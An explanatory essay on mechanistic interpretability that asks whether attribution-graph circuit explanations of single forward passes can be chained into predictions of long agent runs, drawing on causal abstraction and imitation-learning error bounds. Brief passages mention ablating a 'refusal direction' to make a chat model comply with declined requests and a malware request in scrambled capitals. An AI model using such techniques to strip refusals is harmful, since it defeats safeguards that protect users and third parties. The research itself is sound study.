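# Whether circuit explanations of single forward passes add up to explanations of agent behaviour

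## Forward passes, circuits and the agent loop

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by describing the computations inside it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets a demanding standard for understanding a network's decision-making. People must be able to use knowledge of the network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it.

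Many of the field's best-known results concern a language model producing a single word. But companies now run the same kind of model as an agent that browses websites, edits files or executes code over many steps, often with little supervision. People want to predict what the agent will do over a long run, and it is not obvious that explanations of single words are enough to explain that behaviour.

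### One forward pass

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A forward pass is one run of the network from its input to a probability distribution over the next token.

The network first turns each input token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector starts off the residual stream at that token's position: a running total to which every layer adds its output. Attention layers move information between positions, so that the stream at the last word of a sentence can pick up something from a name near the beginning. MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron") work within one position and consist of simple units called neurons. If x₀ is the stream at some position, then one round of attention and MLP does the following, leaving aside some rescaling:

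x₁ = x₀ + Attention(x₀ and the streams at earlier positions)

x₂ = x₁ + MLP(x₁)

A large model repeats this dozens of times. At the end it converts the stream at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The surrounding software then picks a token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the input and runs the network again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 forward passes. Each new token depends on the entire prefix, including the tokens the model has already produced, as *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) notes.

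### What a circuit explanation claims

Explaining a forward pass neuron by neuron does not work well, because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. Many researchers suspect that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons.

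Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in the network's activations (the values it computes during a pass) that stand for recognisable concepts, such as Texas. A circuit is a subgraph of components or features that researchers say carries out a particular computation. A circuit explanation is a causal claim that, on a given input, certain features drive others, which in turn drive the output.

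A weak test of such a claim uses a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from the activations. If a probe can predict from the residual stream which state a city is in, the information is present, but the network may not use it.

Activation patching is a stronger test. It uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as one about Dallas and one about Oakland. Researchers run the model on the Oakland prompt and save its activations, then run it on the Dallas prompt with one activation replaced by the saved value. If the answer shifts towards the one that fits Oakland, that activation helps to cause the answer. If the answer doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the activation may be irrelevant or a parallel route may have made up for the change.

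Steering is a cruder intervention than patching. Researchers add a vector to the activations, or remove one, to change the model's behaviour. For example, removing a single "refusal direction" can make a chat model comply with requests it would otherwise decline. All of these interventions provide evidence about an explanation's faithfulness, which is how closely the explanation reproduces what the model does when it is run in place of the model or tested by intervention.

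### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Patching tests a guess about where to look, but researchers must first come up with the guess. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describe a way to generate many such guesses.

They begin by building a replacement model, for which they train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of every MLP layer in the original. The transcoder consists of features rather than neurons. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed output of that layer and all later ones. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and having many features active at once, since a person can inspect only so many. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of about 235 were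 active per token.

The copy is rough. For Haiku, the reconstruction error came to 21.7% on a normalised scale. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the team compared the most likely next token of the replacement with that of the original, and the two agreed on 50% of test prompts. (The test was a hard one: it kept only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.)

The replacement model gives a different answer from the original half the time, which makes it a poor guide, so the team corrects it for each prompt. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong on that prompt, as an error term, and hold the attention patterns at their values from the original run. These patterns determine how much each position draws on each earlier one. The corrected version, called a local replacement model, matches the original's output on that prompt exactly.

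The match holds by construction and does not guarantee that the two models reach the output by the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function around one point and diverges from it further away.

What the correction buys is simple arithmetic. With attention fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another becomes linear. If feature u has activation a(u), and w(u→v) is the weight that connects it to feature v, then the edge between them has strength

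A(u→v) = a(u) × w(u→v)

and the total input to v is the sum of its incoming edges. An attribution graph lays out these edges for one prompt and one output token. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. Even a short prompt can give rise to millions of edges, so the team prunes the graph to the nodes with the most influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained. People then label the surviving features, mostly by looking at texts on which they are active, and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes".

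The error terms stay in the graph as its unexplained part. They influence later features, but they have no inputs and nobody can say what they represent. Sometimes they outweigh everything else in the graph. When the team traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the team could not trace the refusal back past them.

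The method also takes attention patterns as given, so the graph shows that information moved between positions but not why. For example, when Haiku correctly picks option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to features on option B but doesn't show how the model singled out 1945. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for explaining attention patterns in terms of features, which is built into the graphs.

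### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku continues with "Austin" with 98% probability.

There are two ways in which it might do so. It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, all within one forward pass. Or it might have memorised something close to the whole sentence from its training data. The graph contains these paths:

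- Features for "Dallas", with some contribution from "state", activate a group of features for Texas.
- Features for "capital" activate a group that promotes saying the name of some capital.
- The Texas group and the say-a-capital group jointly raise the probability of "Austin", partly directly and partly through features for saying "Austin" in particular.
- A shortcut runs straight from "Dallas" to the say-Austin features.

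So the model does both. Two-step recall and a shortcut operate side by side.

This is still only a hypothesis about the original model, since the graph describes the replacement. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time in Haiku itself, setting each group to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas features and left the say-a-capital features largely unchanged. The model then offered other state capitals; *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. Suppressing the "capital" group instead weakened the say-a-capital features and left the Texas features largely unchanged.

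In the most telling experiment, the researchers swapped the intermediate state. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features. The model answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still said "Dallas".

Memorisation alone does not easily explain this result. If the model had relied mainly on a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, replacing the Texas features should have left "Austin" as the output. Some other swaps needed a stronger intervention. In those cases the inserted features did not represent a US state, which suggests that this part of the circuit is better suited to states than to other places.

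The evidence has limits. Some of the agreement between the graph and the model's internal features follows automatically from how the researchers intervene, so they put most weight on changes in the final output. Ameisen and colleagues found that the local replacement model and the original respond similarly one layer after a perturbation, but that the discrepancies compound significantly over later layers.

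Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) raise a more philosophical objection in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*. They argue that human researchers supply the categories. Somebody has to decide that a cluster of features means "Texas", and may then mistake that decision for a discovery about the model. The objection has some merit, since Ameisen and colleagues admit to mislabelling features even in two-digit addition, where they could later check each feature against every possible problem. In the Dallas case, though, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before they measured any effects, and the swap had the effect expected from the labels, which would be unlikely if the labels were arbitrary.

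The Dallas example may not be typical. The researchers say that attribution graphs give them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They describe their published cases, including a circuit that selects a rhyme before the model writes the line, as a biased sample of successes. They also say that each case covers a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. Anthropic says in a plain-language summary that each graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

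These statements from March 2025 cover one model and one version of the tools, and the tools have since developed. Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. The one-quarter figure is best read as a starting point for the method, and certainly not as its upper limit.

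### The agent loop

An agent runs a model of this kind in a loop. At each step the model reads its context, which is all the text available to it at that moment: its instructions, its own earlier outputs and whatever has come back from outside. It writes some reasoning and an action, such as a click or a command. The environment, meaning whatever lies outside the model and answers its actions, returns an observation. Write cₜ for the context at step t, aₜ for everything that the model writes at that step, its reasoning included, and oₜ for the observation. Then

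cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + aₜ + oₜ

where "+" means joining texts end to end. (Some systems also shorten or summarise old context; this is the plain case.) The full sequence of contexts, outputs and observations in one run is the trajectory. In the usual set-up the network's weights stay the same throughout. The input changes, and the model has written part of it.

A step is much bigger than a forward pass. If the output aₜ consists of tokens y₁ to yₙ, its probability is a product with one factor for each pass:

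P(aₜ | cₜ) = P(y₁ | cₜ) × P(y₂ | cₜ, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | cₜ, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The Dallas circuit accounts for one factor in a product like this. The environment supplies oₜ, so no circuit in the model accounts for it.

As a made-up but plausible example, an agent run might have 50 steps, with the model writing 300 tokens per step and each observation adding 700. The model performs 50 × 300 = 15,000 forward passes to write its output. Software normally stores the activations for earlier tokens instead of recomputing them, which reduces the work but not the number of passes. By the last step the context has grown by 49,000 tokens, whereas the 2025 graphs covered prompts of no more than about a hundred tokens. At three hours per graph, a full set for the run would take 45,000 hours, or more than twenty years of one person's working time.

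Nobody would attempt a graph for every token, and most tokens do not need one. A closing bracket, for example, rarely needs an explanation. One graph per step might be enough, for the token that determines the action. But somebody has to find that token, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* lists reasoning without a single "crux" token among the cases where the method fails.

Fifty steps is probably modest by current standards. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, reported in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026) that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning it completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. The hours measure human work, not the agent's running time, and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

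If researchers had a faithful circuit explanation of every forward pass that mattered in such a run, could they chain those explanations together to predict the trajectory and how it would change under intervention? Or would explaining the agent require something that no explanation of a single pass contains?

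## What it means for explanations of single steps to compose

The idea that explanations of single passes "add up" to an explanation of an agent can mean at least three things:

- The construction claim: a sequence of forward passes and environment responses produces the trajectory.
- The prediction claim: simplified accounts of those passes, chained together, predict the trajectory and how it would change under intervention.
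- The understanding claim: the chained account is short enough for a person to understand.

Nobody denies the construction claim, which is true of every agent that runs in the loop described above because that is how the software works. The dispute is about the claims concerning prediction and understanding, which don't necessarily follow from the construction claim, though it is easy to assume they do.

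### The full execution trace

An agent's run has one explanation that composes perfectly, which is a full trace of the computation with every operation written out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call such a trace the "straightforward explanation" and point out that every network has one for any output it gives. The trace amounts to a formal proof that a particular input leads to that output, but they say it is neither concise nor illuminating.

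The traces of single passes can be joined into a complete account of a trajectory by adding the random draw that picked each token and whatever the environment returned. But this account would be enormous. A model with 10 billion parameters needs roughly 20 billion arithmetic operations per token, so the trace of the made-up run of 50 steps and 15,000 passes would list some 300 trillion operations for the agent's own output alone.

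Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) concede in *Causal Abstraction* that, in an obvious sense, "we already know all the low-level causal facts" about a deep learning model. People still lack an account they can understand. An agent's behaviour consists entirely of its forward passes, but this establishes only that a complete low-level trace of the behaviour exists, not that circuits explain it. A circuit explanation is useful because it leaves details out, and a detail left out of step 3 may matter at step 30.

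Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression, arguing that a good explanation condenses observations so that a person can reproduce them or predict new ones. Compression alone is not enough, since a zip file rarely helps anyone understand the data in it. They add that the length of a human-readable explanation should not depend on how many input examples it covers.

The natural extension to agents is that an explanation should not grow in proportion to the number of steps it covers. If every step needs its own one-page circuit description, a run of 50 steps takes 50 pages and a run of 500 takes 500. But if the steps all share one circuit, one page describing that circuit and a sentence saying it drives every step would be enough. Whether we can claim to understand a run therefore depends more on how much its steps have in common than on how many there are.

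### From passes to predictions

Here is the argument for the prediction claim, premise by premise:

1. The forward passes, the random choice of tokens and the environment's responses together determine the trajectory.
2. Each forward pass that matters has a simplified account that is faithful to it.
3. If a faithful account replaces one part of a process, the result of the process stays the same.
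4. So the chained accounts predict the trajectory and how it would change under intervention.

Premise 1 is the construction claim, and premise 2 is an uncertain empirical claim. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) calls a version of premise 2 localizability, the assumption that researchers can trace a behaviour to a few components, at a few positions, within one step. The paper notes that many components often contribute to a failure together, and that a decision need not be located in one feature at one timestep. But suppose premise 2 is true.

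The gap is in premise 3, which uses "faithful" in a stronger sense than premise 2 does. In premise 2, it means that the account closely reproduces the pass on the inputs researchers tested, whereas premise 3 requires the account to reproduce the pass exactly on every input the chain might supply.

Each of the local replacement models of Ameisen and colleagues matches the original model's output exactly on the prompt it was built for. If researchers built one for every pass in a recorded run and chained them, the chain would reproduce the run perfectly, by construction. But if the observation at step 5 were changed, every context from step 6 onwards would be different, and each later replacement model would be given a prompt it wasn't built for. The perfect match on the recorded run is therefore no evidence about how the agent would behave after the change.

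*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) describes a similar gap inside a single network. Researchers need separate evidence for whether a component affects the output, which operation it performs, and how the components' operations depend on one another, because establishing one of these does not establish the next. To test the dependencies, they have to perturb particular inputs or paths and check whether the intermediate quantities change as predicted. Similarly, a researcher could correctly describe each of an agent's fifty steps and still not know how step 12 depends on step 3.

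Such dependencies may well make up much of the explanation. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) distinguishes a step's direct effect on the final decision from its total effect, which includes its effects through later steps. A step can have almost no direct effect but a large total effect, purely because it changed what the agent did at a later step. For example, a coding agent might read a settings file at step 3 and, because of what it finds there, run a different set of tests at step 12. The settings file doesn't appear in the final answer, but the answer would have been different without it.

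The same paper seems to go too far in claiming that this distinction does not exist within a single forward pass because no later component "re-decides". Causal mediation analysis separates direct effects from indirect ones, and Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, traces its use inside single networks back to 2020. Hu and colleagues report that when researchers remove an attention head, later components can partly make up for the loss. In an agent, the later step also makes a new random draw and may have a new observation as input.

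### Four conditions

The argument goes through if four conditions hold:

- Coverage: each account holds on the contexts that the agent actually reaches, and on those it would reach under the interventions of interest.
- Fit: the output of each account fixes the input of the next, at the same level of detail.
- Bounded error: small errors in the accounts do not grow into large errors about the run.
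- Environment: something supplies the environment's responses, including responses to actions that the agent did not take in the recorded run.

Researchers have to test coverage experimentally, because a circuit they found on a ten-word prompt may not still operate after 40,000 tokens of browsing. Coverage also depends on which interventions people care about. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* uses five: resampling a step's action, forcing an action, forcing an observation, altering the context and altering the policy. It avoids deleting steps, since that puts the system in a state it would not normally reach. An account might predict the effects of resampling well and the effects of forced observations badly, so the prediction claim is incomplete unless it specifies which interventions it covers.

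The environment condition is trivially met for a recorded run, because the observations are in the log. But if researchers intervene on the agent, it may click a link it didn't click in the recorded run, and the log won't contain the resulting page. Researchers must then rerun the real environment or simulate it. This is easy for a chess game, harder for a live website, and harder still when the environment includes a person who answers emails.

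Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the explanation of the model in isolation, and observe that "only systems behave". On their definition, no purely mechanistic account can meet the environment condition. This is a fair point about the limits of the field but not a strong objection to composition, because a circuit account of the model combined with an ordinary file system simulator could still predict what the agent does to the files.

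### Summarising and updating

The fit condition is the easiest to overlook, and the theory of causal abstraction makes it precise. The theory asks when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a detailed one. Following earlier work by Rubenstein and colleagues (2017), Geiger and colleagues use two translations: τ turns states of the detailed model M into states of the simple model M\*, and ω turns interventions on M into interventions on M\*. The simple model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every intervention I in a chosen set,

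τ(Solve(M under I)) = Solve(M\* under ω(I))

where "Solve" means working out the values of all the variables. People can intervene on the detailed model, run it and then summarise the result, or they can translate the intervention and run the simple model. Both routes must lead to the same place. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, state a similar requirement for circuits: computing and then mapping must give the same result as mapping and then computing. The Dallas experiment tested one instance. Replacing the Texas features with California features had the effect that replacing "Texas" with "California" has in the two-step algorithm.

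The extension to an agent is short. Let F be one full step of the real system, which takes a context c to the next context, with the environment included and the random draws held constant. Let τ summarise a context, for example as "on the payment page, cheapest flight in the basket". Let G be the simplified account, which takes one summary to the next. Fit then requires

τ(F(c)) = G(τ(c))

for every context c that the account is supposed to cover. In other words, updating and then summarising must equal summarising and then updating. If the equation holds, two steps chain by substitution:

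τ(F(F(c))) = G(τ(F(c))) = G(G(τ(c)))

and the same move works for any number of steps. G may even differ from step to step, provided that neighbouring accounts use the same summary where they meet. To predict the effects of interventions, the equation must also hold when researchers intervene on F and G in matching ways.

Two correct explanations can easily fail this test. Suppose one circuit explanation shows that the agent puts the cheapest flight in the basket at step 10, and another shows that it buys travel insurance at step 11 if the flight is non-refundable. These explanations do not chain, because the summary "cheapest flight" leaves out whether the flight is refundable. Two contexts with the same summary can therefore lead to different next steps, so no function G exists. Researchers have to add refundability to the summary, because further study of either circuit will not produce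 G.

Researchers could keep adding detail to the summary until it is the whole text of the context. Explanations of successive steps would then fit together automatically, because in a plain agent loop with fixed weights, the text is all that the next step inherits from the model's past. This is an advantage over studying brains and economies, where nobody can inspect the complete state between one moment and the next. But an explanation at that level has to get every token right, and it approaches the trace in length. Adding detail helps the explanations fit together but makes them harder to understand, and I think the dispute over composition is mainly about whether any level of detail can satisfy both needs.

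Geiger and colleagues note that the composition of exact transformations is itself an exact transformation. This theorem concerns levels of description. If features faithfully summarise neurons, and an algorithm faithfully summarises the features, then the algorithm faithfully summarises the neurons. The theorem does not show that explanations of successive steps, such as steps 10 and 11, combine into an explanation of both.

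Their treatment of bubble sort is more encouraging. Bubble sort goes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are out of order, until no swaps remain. They write it as a causal model with a new row of variables for each pass through the list, and infinitely many rows. They then discard the variables for individual comparisons, merge the history of each position into one variable, and keep only its final value. In the resulting model, the output is the sorted list. This holds for lists of any length, however many passes they need.

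So a long iterated process can have a very short and exact account, but this account omits when each swap happened. It helped that the researchers knew the algorithm in advance, which nobody does for a language-model agent.

Exact accounts of real networks are rare, so Geiger and colleagues also define an approximate version. It measures how far apart two results are under interventions drawn from a probability distribution, then summarises those distances with a statistic such as the average. In one example, the detailed model adds whole numbers and the simple model adds only multiples of 10. Rounding down turns 17 + 25 into 10 + 20 = 30, but the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. The average error is 4.5. Adding fifty numbers this way raises the average error to 49 × 4.5, or about 220, because each addition loses another 4.5 on average and later additions don't correct the loss.

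The score also depends on the input distribution, so a score of 99% on short factual prompts may not hold on other prompts. Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on simple logical functions such as XOR and found several circuits with no error and several incompatible algorithms with perfect causal alignment. These networks have so few possible inputs that the competing accounts agree on every output. Tests on a language model cover a tiny fraction of its possible inputs, so two accounts with equal test scores may predict different outputs at step 30 of an agent's run.

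### How errors grow

Suppose an account is right about 99% of steps and its errors are independent. The probability that it is right about every step of a 50-step run is 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.61. At 95% per step, the probability is 0.08. To be right about every step in 90% of runs, the account would need to be right about 99.8% of steps. Accounts of single tokens would need to be even more accurate, since 99.99% accuracy over 15,000 passes gives only a 0.22 probability of being right about all of them.

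This result depends heavily on the misses being independent. Suppose per-step accuracy stays at 99%. If all the misses fall in the same 1% of runs, perhaps those that involve one unusual website, the account is right at every step in the other 99%. If no two misses fall in the same run, it is right at every step in only half of the runs.

These figures also assume that the account is as accurate after a miss as before it. Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert, gives reason to doubt this. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) reports a result by Ross and Bagnell that a learner that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps once it acts for itself. For example, a program that has learned only from good drivers has seen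 little except the middle of the lane, so it has no examples to follow after it drifts towards the verge.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition in two lines. The probability that the first error comes at step t is ε(1−ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If the learner is then lost for good, it gets the remaining T − t + 1 steps wrong, counting the step of the error itself. Summing over t gives the third column of this table, for a run of 50 steps:

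| Error rate per step | Wrong steps if each error stays isolated (Tε) | Wrong steps if the first error spoils the rest | Upper bound (T²ε, at most T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 32.5 | 50 |

Neither paper is about circuit explanations, so applying the bounds here is an inference. The real model is the expert, and the chained account is the learner that imitates it. When researchers run the account forward, any wrong prediction it makes enters the context. The account must then predict what the model would do in a context that the model might never have produced and on which nobody has tested the account. This is the same coverage condition as before, and the bounds quantify it.

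The account does much better if researchers give it the real context at every step, because its mistakes then cannot affect later steps. The expected number of mistakes is Tε. This is good enough for commentary on a run, live or afterwards, but not for forecasting a run before it starts or working out what would have happened if step 5 had gone differently.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* introduces a training method whose mistakes grow in proportion to Tε rather than quadratically, because it aims for good performance in the situations that the learner's own actions bring about. The equivalent for circuits would be to test and repair the single-step accounts on the contexts that the chained account generates. However, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm avoids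 quadratic growth in the worst environments.

*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) indicates that a policy's errors would not compound if its accuracy guarantee held in all states at once and the learner knew how the environment responds. Circuit explanations would likewise need to cover every state and be paired with an exact model of the environment, which would be hard to achieve on the open web.

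*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, exceeding the quadratic bound, when actions are continuous, as with the movements of a robot arm. Text agents probably have some protection, because an explanation can get the activations slightly wrong and still predict the right token, so the next pass starts from exactly the right text.

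### Recovery and outcomes

An account can often recover from a miss, although the pessimistic column of the table assumes that it never does. Suppose an agent opens the right folder, but the account predicts that it will open the wrong one. A good account will then predict that the agent finds the folder empty, goes back and opens the right one. The predicted run then rejoins the real one, so the miss affects only a few steps rather than the rest of the run.

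A toy calculation illustrates the difference. If the miss rate stays at 1% per step and an account that has gone off course has a 20% chance per step of rejoining the real run, it gets about 2.2 of the 50 steps wrong on average, compared with 10.9 without recovery. The probability that it is on course at step 50 rises from 61% to 95%. The 20% is invented, and real rates must come from experiments that rerun an agent many times from a chosen point. Some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending an email, allow no recovery, and the pessimistic column may be about right after an agent takes one of them.

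An account of one part of a system can also be wrong because it leaves out how the system recovers from disruption. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that were preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern, but when they silenced the area in both hemispheres, activity did not recover by the end of the delay period. Anyone who had explained one hemisphere in isolation would have expected silencing it to cause lasting disruption. Similarly, a circuit account that explains an agent's mistake but omits whatever leads the agent to notice mistakes will predict failures that the agent actually avoids.

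A reasonable account predicts how likely various results are. It doesn't need to predict the exact text, since the model itself soon produces different wording when run twice from the same context with random token choices. For agents, the results that matter tend to be outcomes. *From Features to Actions* (2026) attributes correctness and failure to the full trajectory rather than to an individual decision.

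Outcomes are usually easier to predict than tokens, because the probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the trajectories that end in it. A coding agent can describe the same bug fix in many ways, so an explanation that gets the wording wrong can still predict the fix correctly. This advantage disappears when the outcome depends on one close decision, such as whether the agent asks for permission before it deletes a database.

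Outcomes can also be too easy to predict. If an agent completes 90% of tasks of some kind, anyone who always predicts success will be right 90% of the time without knowing anything about the mechanism. This is why the prediction claim includes interventions.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this sort in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, although with edits to prompts rather than long agent runs. Their pipeline looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, such as a coding error caused by two misleading parameter names. It then edits the prompt and resamples the model to measure how often the behaviour still occurs. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiments, predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour, using either the transcript alone or the transcript plus a tool for reading the first model's activations.

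None of the three tools improved on the transcript alone, and this held across two target models and three families of predictor. The tools' output usually described the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that the feature caused the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of the behaviours were fairly simple, and that interpretability tools may be more useful for sophisticated ones.

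The result suggests a sensible baseline, which is that a chained account of an agent should predict the effects of interventions better than a careful reader of the transcript can. The transcript of a fifty-step run gives that reader a lot of information. The result doesn't count directly against circuit explanations, because none of the three tools produces a circuit, and a circuit explanation does include claims about causes.

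## What the context, past outputs and the environment add to a single pass

One argument against circuit explanations of agents is that an agent's behaviour depends on things no forward pass contains, such as the history of the run, the agent's earlier outputs and the website it is using. Whether this is true depends on what it means for a forward pass to contain something.

Suppose a coding agent opens a README file at step 3 and reads a warning not to edit a certain folder. At step 40 it leaves that folder alone. The warning is still in the context, so the pass that picks the action at step 40 has it as input. But an explanation of that pass won't show that the warning is there because the agent chose at step 3 to open the README instead of going straight to the code. The premise that a single pass leaves out earlier causes is therefore false if it refers to the causes of the next token,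 but closer to the truth if it refers to the process that produced them. How much follows from this for explanations of agent behaviour is a further question.

### The context screens off the history

In the plain agent loop, write c for the context, including whatever the model has already written at the current step, and h for the rest of the run's history. Then

P(next token | c, h) = P(next token | c)

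The context statistically screens off the history, so someone who knows the exact context cannot predict the next token any better by learning how that context arose.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare this to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word. Progress carries over only if it is on the board, but the board need not show every calculation, and the person may use abbreviations that mislead an onlooker.

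They also stress that different computations can lead to the same state. Their example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, ...). Each call reads the numbers so far and appends the next one. The program needs the earlier numbers to compute 42, but nobody could tell from them which algorithm it uses.

If researchers have the model's weights, they are in a better position than this example suggests. As Levy and colleagues note, every pass over the full text recreates the model's earlier internal states exactly. Researchers can therefore recover every computation the model performed in the run, including the odds it gave to each token it wrote. The missing piece is the link from those odds to the text, since software outside the network draws each token. A circuit explanation of step 40 takes the words in the context as given, just as the Dallas graph takes "Dallas"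 as given, even when the model wrote those words itself. (Some methods try to follow influence across this gap.)

### The random draw

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, point out that the forward computation is deterministic even when the output is not. If a pass gives "archive" a probability of 70% and "delete" 30%, a complete account of the pass explains those probabilities but not why a particular run produced "delete".

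Levy and colleagues deal with this by counting the random seed as part of the input, so that the same context and seed always produce the same token. But a seed is an arbitrary number, and citing it explains very little. Once the software has drawn "delete", the word is part of the context like any other, and an agent may spend forty steps dealing with the results of what was in effect a random choice.

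The randomness in sampling can be part of the model's computation, not just noise around it. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) proves that random sampling lets a model that writes out intermediate tokens estimate the number of solutions to some problems for which exact counting is intractable. For example, a program can estimate what share of a huge set of candidates meets some condition by drawing a few hundred at random and checking them. If we assumed the model always output the most probable token, we would predict the same candidate on every draw and badly misdescribe this computation.

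### Seventeen bits and a third of a megabyte

A single token conveys little information. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives the capacity of n text tokens as n × log₂|V|, where |V| is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 128,000, each token carries at most about 17 bits, and a 300-token output carries at most about 5,100 bits, or 640 bytes.

The activations are far bigger. At each layer, every position produces vectors called keys and values, which software stores in a key-value cache so that later positions can read them through attention. According to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, stores 0.33 megabytes per token, which is about 150,000 times 17 bits. Other designs store less. DeepSeek-V2, for example, needs 0.069 megabytes per token.

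In a standard decoder, the type of network most chatbots and agents use, the cache is a function of the text and the weights. Anyone can delete the cache and rebuild it by running the network over the same text. So although the cache takes up more storage than the text, it can't hold any fact about the run that the text and weights don't already determine.

The cache holds the results of earlier computation. The list of moves in a chess game determines who is winning, but a reader has to analyse the position to find out, and a note saying "White is winning" saves that work. Cached activations are like such notes, except that they need not correspond to any words on the page. Earlier text affects later generation through these activations. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes later generation as depending exclusively on the accumulated keys and values, not on the token sequence itself.

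Experiments that change the cache but not the text show that cached content affects a model's later output. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) fixed the text of a first exchange with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, and steered its middle layers towards a concept such as "love" or "programming" while it computed the cache for that exchange. They then switched the steering off and asked the model whether somebody had injected a concept. When the prompt included a document about how such detection might work, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from about 0.8% to 39.9%. The visible text was identical with and without the injection, so the difference must have come from the cached states.

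The effect depends heavily on the prompt. Without the document, the probability of "yes" rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues could also partly recover which of nine concepts they had injected (up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits), though the model never identified cats or bread. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that a model steered only while it read the prompt detected the steering about as often as when it was steered throughout, but named the right concept much less often, especially when the steering was in later layers.

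*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a more practical version of the same intervention, in which a single edit to the cached keys and values induces structured reasoning in the model's later output. All of these researchers put something into the cache that the text would not have produced. Their results show that later passes use the cached content, but not that an ordinary agent has a private memory beyond its text.

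### When software edits the context

In many agents, the software that runs the loop, often called a scaffold, cuts the oldest text or replaces it with a summary. The information still available to the agent then depends on what the scaffold does with the cache of the model's earlier computations.

| What the scaffold does with old text | What researchers need to reproduce the next pass |
|---|---|
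| Keeps it | The full text |
| Cuts or summarises it, then recomputes the cache | The text that remains |
| Cuts or summarises it, but keeps the cached states of later text | The saved states, or a log of the old text and of when the scaffold removed it |

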